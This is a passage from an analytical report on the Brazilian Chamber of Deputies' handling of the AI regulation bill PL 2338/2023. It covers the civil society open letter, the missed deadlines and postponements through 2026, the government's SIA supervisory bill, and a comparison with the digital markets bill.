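According to Rodrigues and colleagues, speakers at the hearings who preferred a new regulator worried that giving the work to existing authorities would overload them and create overlapping powers. Those who favoured the ANPD and Anatel replied that using them would be cheaper and legally safer. CGI.br supported the ANPD as coordinator. It has also offered to join CRIA, one of the bodies that would help run the system, so it has an interest in the system's design.

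### The open letter on transparency

The commission's work plan, published by the Câmara dos Deputados, set aside November and December 2025 for debating and voting on the report. On 10 December, 15 days after Ribeiro's deadline for finishing it, Coalizão Direitos na Rede published an open letter to deputies. Its 49 signatories asked Ribeiro to release his report and deputies to give civil society time to study any changes to the Senate's version. Transparência Brasil's *Open letter* (2025) reproduces the full text and the list of signatories.

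The signatories included digital-rights groups such as Data Privacy Brasil, Intervozes and IP.rec, along with associations of screenwriters, film editors and dubbing artists, a journalists' union, a street vendors' movement and Idec. The number of signatories overstates how many independent groups signed, because the coalition signed alongside several of its own members. Even so, the list shows that creators and digital-rights groups were working together. The letter combined their demands: payment and transparency for rights holders, independent audits of algorithms, and specific rules for AI in criminal justice.

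The organisations praised the Chamber for holding a serious debate but called the opportunities for civil society to speak "extremely limited". They wanted each sector to have an equal, or at least balanced, number of speakers. They said the hearing of 10 June 2025, for example, had included one woman, one representative of a civil society organisation and no Black or Indigenous speakers.

The organisations' count of civil society representatives is open to dispute. Rodrigues and colleagues, writing for Data Privacy Brasil, classified a third of that day's speakers, or two of the six, as civil society. The hearings on competitiveness and infrastructure, where the researchers found no civil society speakers, would have been stronger examples. The organisations' separate point about race and gender cannot be checked against the study's sector figures.

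The request for time to read the report was modest, since Ribeiro could rewrite the whole bill and outside groups could not check his changes until he published them. In a public note, CGI.br also asked for enough time between the presentation of his text and the final plenary vote. When Transparência Brasil posted the letter on 15 December, it reported no reply from Ribeiro, Canziani or Motta. In March 2026 CGI.br was still basing its detailed recommendations on the Senate's text.

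Neither industry nor civil society seems to have commented publicly on the referral when Motta announced it in April 2025, so it is unclear whether they saw the special commission as room for debate, a chance to weaken the bill or a source of delay. The open letter praised the Chamber eight months later, but for the debate that followed the referral. Its signatories also wanted the commission to finish quickly.

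## The timetable and the postponements

The commission had two formal timetables: a time limit in the Chamber's internal rules and its own work plan. Ribeiro and Motta later announced other dates. All of these dates passed without a vote, and by 3 December 2026 Ribeiro's report had still not appeared.

### Who set each deadline

Under article 52 of the rules, the commission has 10 plenary sessions to deal with PL 2338/2023 because the bill has priority. The rapporteur gets half of that time to write the report. Some press accounts put the limit at 40 sessions, which is the limit for bills on the ordinary track. Congresso em Foco, for example, wrote in May 2025 that special commissions generally get 40 and can have more.

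Ten sessions take a few weeks, and the commission planned hearings until September, so its members evidently did not expect to meet the limit. A commission can continue after its time runs out, but the president of the Chamber may then send the bill to the plenary without waiting for the commission's opinion. Motta could have done this from about the middle of 2025, but doing so then would have meant overriding a rapporteur he had picked himself, before most of the hearings had taken place.

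The work plan published by the Câmara dos Deputados was more realistic, but it was the commission's own timetable and did not commit Motta to a date for the plenary.

| Set by | What was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Internal rules | Commission's opinion within 10 plenary sessions | The limit passed during the hearings |
| Commission's work plan, May 2025 | Report by 25 November 2025, then debate and a vote by the end of December | No vote in 2025 |
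| Ribeiro, late 2025 | Vote before the summer recess | No vote |
| Motta, June 2026 | Commission vote by 9 June, with the bill then going to the plenary | On 9 June Motta ruled out a vote that week |

### The end of 2025

Ribeiro had said he would put the bill to a vote before the late-December recess. At an event that month, he said he would finish his text within days, according to Correio Braziliense's *IA pode gerar novo embate entre os Poderes* (2025). The newspaper reported on 22 December that the commission had ended the year without voting and that Ribeiro had not answered its request for comment.

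The lawyers and political scientists it interviewed mostly worried about the October 2026 general elections. Marcelo Senise, who heads an institute that campaigns for AI regulation, called the effect on the elections "devastating", because Brazil would have no solid set of laws against malicious uses of AI. Elias Tavares, a political scientist, expected the electoral court to fill the gap, as it had done with disinformation in earlier campaigns. He pointed out that members of Congress often complain about judges making policy, and said their own inaction invites it.

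A December vote would have come too late for most of this. Changes to the electoral process must become law at least a year before polling day, and Alexandre Basílio, another of the lawyers, noted that this deadline had passed on 4 October 2025. The commission had held its last hearing four days earlier. The electoral court's own rules already banned deepfakes in campaign material and required clear labels on other uses of AI, and the court was due to update them by March 2026.

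The delay mattered more outside elections. Matheus Puppe, a lawyer who advises a digital-law committee, said the court could regulate campaigns but that algorithmic transparency, audits and liability needed a national law. Alisson Possa, a professor of digital law, blamed the delay on strong pressure from large foreign technology companies, which opposed a tougher framework. The hearings showed that companies had lobbied for a lighter text, but Possa gave no evidence that they had delayed Ribeiro's report.

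### The government's bill to create the SIA

On 8 December 2025, 13 days after Ribeiro's report was due, President Lula sent Congress a separate bill to create the SIA, the national system for supervising AI. The Senate text, which a senator had introduced, already contained such a system, but Article 61 of the Constitution lets only the president propose laws that create bodies within the federal administration. The Supreme Court can strike down provisions that break this rule, even if the president has signed the law.

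The risk was therefore that the law's enforcement provisions would be invalidated while the duties on companies remained in force. A company facing a fine, for instance, could have argued that the authority imposing it had no valid legal basis.

After describing PL 2338/2023, the three ministers who signed the proposal concluded that the Executive should itself initiate a bill on how it would organise to meet the new demands. Marques Junior (2025), a director of the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers, reproduced their reasons when he asked the institute to study the bill. The ministers did not say outright that the Senate text was unconstitutional, but their conclusion closely fits the constitutional rule, and it is hard to see another reason for the government to send a second bill on a system the Senate had already approved.

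The government also used the opportunity to change the system. Its bill has four main parts:

- **A council of ministers.** The new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA) would bring together the heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD. It would approve strategic guidelines for regulators and could ask them to review the list of high-risk uses.
- **The ANPD.** It would issue binding general rules, such as those on the format of algorithmic impact assessments. It would also have full power to regulate, inspect and punish in activities that have no regulator of their own.
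- **Sector regulators.** They would write specific rules and enforce the law in their own markets. With the ANPD, they could add high-risk uses and, within the council's guidelines, relax or waive duties.
- **Two advisory committees.** One would represent civil society and business, and the other would consist of scientists and specialists.

This gave the CNI, the industry confederation, only part of what it had asked for. Sector regulators would keep the leading role in their markets, but the ANPD would do much more than coordinate. The council would also give ministers more influence over how strictly regulators applied the law.

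The government's bill could not replace PL 2338/2023 because it refers to high-risk uses and impact assessments without listing the uses or companies' duties. It also lets regulators punish without setting any fines. The two texts had to fit together, and Ribeiro said he would incorporate the government's bill into his own. He planned to do the same with Redata, a special tax regime for data centres.

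Both additions gave him more to negotiate just before the recess. They also meant that the Chamber would almost certainly amend the Senate's text and have to send it back. Merging the bills may not remove all legal doubt. Ribeiro could argue that the president had now exercised his right to propose the system, but the final law would still be a senator's bill, and someone could challenge the law in court on that ground.

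### Motta's statement of 9 June 2026

In an interview on the weekend of 6 and 7 June 2026, Motta said he would work for the commission to vote by 9 June and for the bill then to go to the plenary, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). He expected a vote by the end of the month. He also said freedom could be combined with some form of accountability. *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda* (Sobreira, 2026) listed AI among the main subjects in Congress that week.

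On 9 June, Motta ruled out a vote that week while speaking to journalists on his way into a meeting of party leaders. He cited the state of the report, a blocked agenda and talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*).

Ribeiro was still writing the report more than six months after the deadline in the work plan, and the commission had nothing to vote on without it. Motta had named a date for the vote before the text was finished, although he was better placed than almost anyone to know how far Ribeiro had got.

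Brazil's president can request urgency for bills he has introduced. If the Chamber does not vote on such a bill within 45 days, the bill blocks most other plenary votes until deputies deal with it. In June, a government bill blocked the agenda in this way. It would reduce the maximum working week and end the "6x1" schedule of six working days followed by one day off.

The Chamber had already passed a constitutional amendment on the same subject, and the amendment was waiting in the Senate. Motta therefore asked the government to withdraw the urgency, as Brasil de Fato's *Motta pede ao governo retirada de urgência do PL da escala 6×1* (2026) reported on 10 June. He made this a condition for holding a vote on another bill that the government wanted. Lima (2026), in *Trancamento da pauta pode azedar novamente relação do governo com Motta*, described him as irritated at being unable to schedule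 bills. Marcelo Ribeiro (2026), in Veja's *Urgência constitucional de Lula deve impor lentidão ainda maior na Câmara*, expected mostly virtual sittings because there was so little of importance to vote on.

Motta could end the block by holding a vote on the working-week bill. On 12 June he scheduled that vote for the following week, using the same text as the constitutional amendment, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Motta manobra contra tática do governo e pauta projeto de lei* (2026). A blocked agenda stops plenary votes, while committees can normally keep working. The block made a plenary vote on AI unlikely that week, but it does not explain why the commission had not voted.

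The Senate has the final word on the Chamber's changes, so deputies had good reason to find out in advance which ones senators would accept. O Dia's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026) described agreement with the Senate as a condition for the vote, but it quoted Motta as saying only that the conversation was under way and that they were seeing how it would turn out. He did not say which provisions were in dispute.

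Of the three obstacles, only the missing report prevented the commission from voting. The rules did not require an agreement with the Senate, and the block on the agenda was temporary.

### The wait until after the elections

Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported on 16 July that Congress had postponed the vote again, this time until after the October elections. All 513 seats in the Chamber were up for election, and deputies spend much of August and September of an election year campaigning in their states.

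The delay left companies unsure what rules would come next. A firm developing a recruitment tool in July 2026, for example, could not know whether it would have to carry out an impact assessment or which authority would check it. Startupi, a news site for startups, complained that the delay left companies in a regulatory vacuum while they had to adapt immediately to the electoral court's strict AI rules. "Vacuum" is too strong, since data protection, consumer and copyright law already apply to AI. But each postponement also put off the cost of compliance for companies that expected the heaviest duties.

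Standing committees meanwhile continued to work on narrower AI bills. In June the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on consumers' rights that includes transparency duties, human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits against algorithmic discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). In August the same committee approved PL 6706/25, by the deputy Amom Mandel, which would amend Brazil's main internet law to make clear that data protection rules cover data used by AI systems, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*.

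Neither approval turned a bill into law, but the consumer bill overlaps with PL 2338/2023 because both provide for human review. If deputies passed both, companies might have to follow two versions of the same right. Senise had warned about this in December 2025, when he counted more than 230 AI bills by deputies and said they should all go through the special commission to avoid a patchwork of rules.

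The Chamber did group some of the deputies' AI bills. On 1 October 2026, three days before the first round of the elections, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) described PL 2338/2023 as under discussion in the Chamber with 37 other bills attached. Attached bills deal with the same or a related subject and move together. The Senate's bill leads the group because the Chamber's rules give Senate bills precedence. The rapporteur must also give an opinion on the others. By Senise's count, the group covered about one in six of the deputies' bills on AI.

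On 2 December, after the elections, Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess due to start on 23 December. Grandi (2026), in *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*, reported that the 2027 budget was a main priority. Also on 2 December, the Chamber approved urgency for 16 bills, including one on the taxation of data centre services. It is unclear whether this bill was Redata. If it was, deputies had begun to advance part of Ribeiro's planned package without the rest.

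### The digital markets bill

On 3 December 2026 the Chamber passed another contested technology bill, PL 4675/25, on competition in digital markets. The government had introduced it less than 15 months earlier, in September 2025. By the time of the vote, the AI bill had been in the Chamber for more than 20 months.

The bill creates a new department in Cade, Brazil's competition authority, to investigate large digital platforms and prepare decisions on special obligations for them. Cade's tribunal would still make the final decisions. The plenary approved a new version by the rapporteur, Aliel Machado of the Green Party, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*.

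On 17 November Motta postponed the vote on this bill too, for lack of consensus, while Machado was still seeking support from the parties, as Oliveira and Feitosa (2026) reported in *Sem consenso, votação do PL das big techs é adiada na Câmara*. Motta said the vote should take place the following week, according to Vilanova (2026) in *Votação do PL das big techs deverá ficar para a próxima semana*. On 2 December party leaders told him there was still resistance. He acknowledged the disagreements but refused to delay again, according to RedeTV!'s *Líderes apontam resistência a PL das big techs* (2026). The Chamber voted on 3 December.

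Deputies settled the remaining disputes on the floor. They rejected an amendment by Bia Kicis of the PL that would have let Cade designate a company for special obligations only after a final ruling against it for anti-competitive conduct. They also rejected one that would have given Congress the final decision on designations. The left-wing Psol failed to remove a provision that lets companies charge for making their systems work with other companies' systems.

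On social media, Motta welcomed the approval of the digital markets bill. According to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*, he said that such a fast-changing market needed clear rules and stressed that the bill prohibits any interference with content moderation or freedom of expression.

He could have made much the same argument for the AI bill, which also leaves content moderation to other laws. But the digital markets bill was easier to pass. It deals with one area of law and gives the work to an existing authority. Because the president introduced it, it avoided the constitutional problem of the Senate's SIA. It also started in the Chamber, so deputies did not have to agree with the Senate first, and they will have the final say if senators amend it. Above all, Machado had produced a text that parties could negotiate over and amend.

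The comparison weakens one explanation for the AI bill's delay, because Motta was willing to hold a vote on technology regulation without full consensus and in the crowded weeks after an election.

### What happens when the legislature ends

The Chamber's current four-year term ends on 31 January 2027, and the new deputies take office the next day. The recess starts on 23 December, so 22 December is in practice the last day for an ordinary vote.

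The bill will survive the end of the legislature. Under Article 105 of the Chamber's rules, unfinished bills are shelved at that point, but those that came from the Senate or the president are exempt. The government's SIA bill will therefore remain too.

The special commission is a temporary committee, so under article 22 it will cease to exist when the legislature ends, even if it has not finished its work. Canziani and Ribeiro will then lose their positions as chair and rapporteur. If Ribeiro has not presented a report by then, his draft will have no formal status, although a successor could use it and the hearing records.

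The new Chamber will also elect a president in February 2027, who will decide how to proceed with the bill. The rules that led to a special commission in 2025 would lead to another one, with new members and a new rapporteur, unless deputies chose the urgency procedure instead.

Any changes would then go to a different Senate from the one that passed the bill in 2024. Two thirds of its seats were up for election in October 2026, so an understanding Motta reached with the current senators might not hold with their successors.
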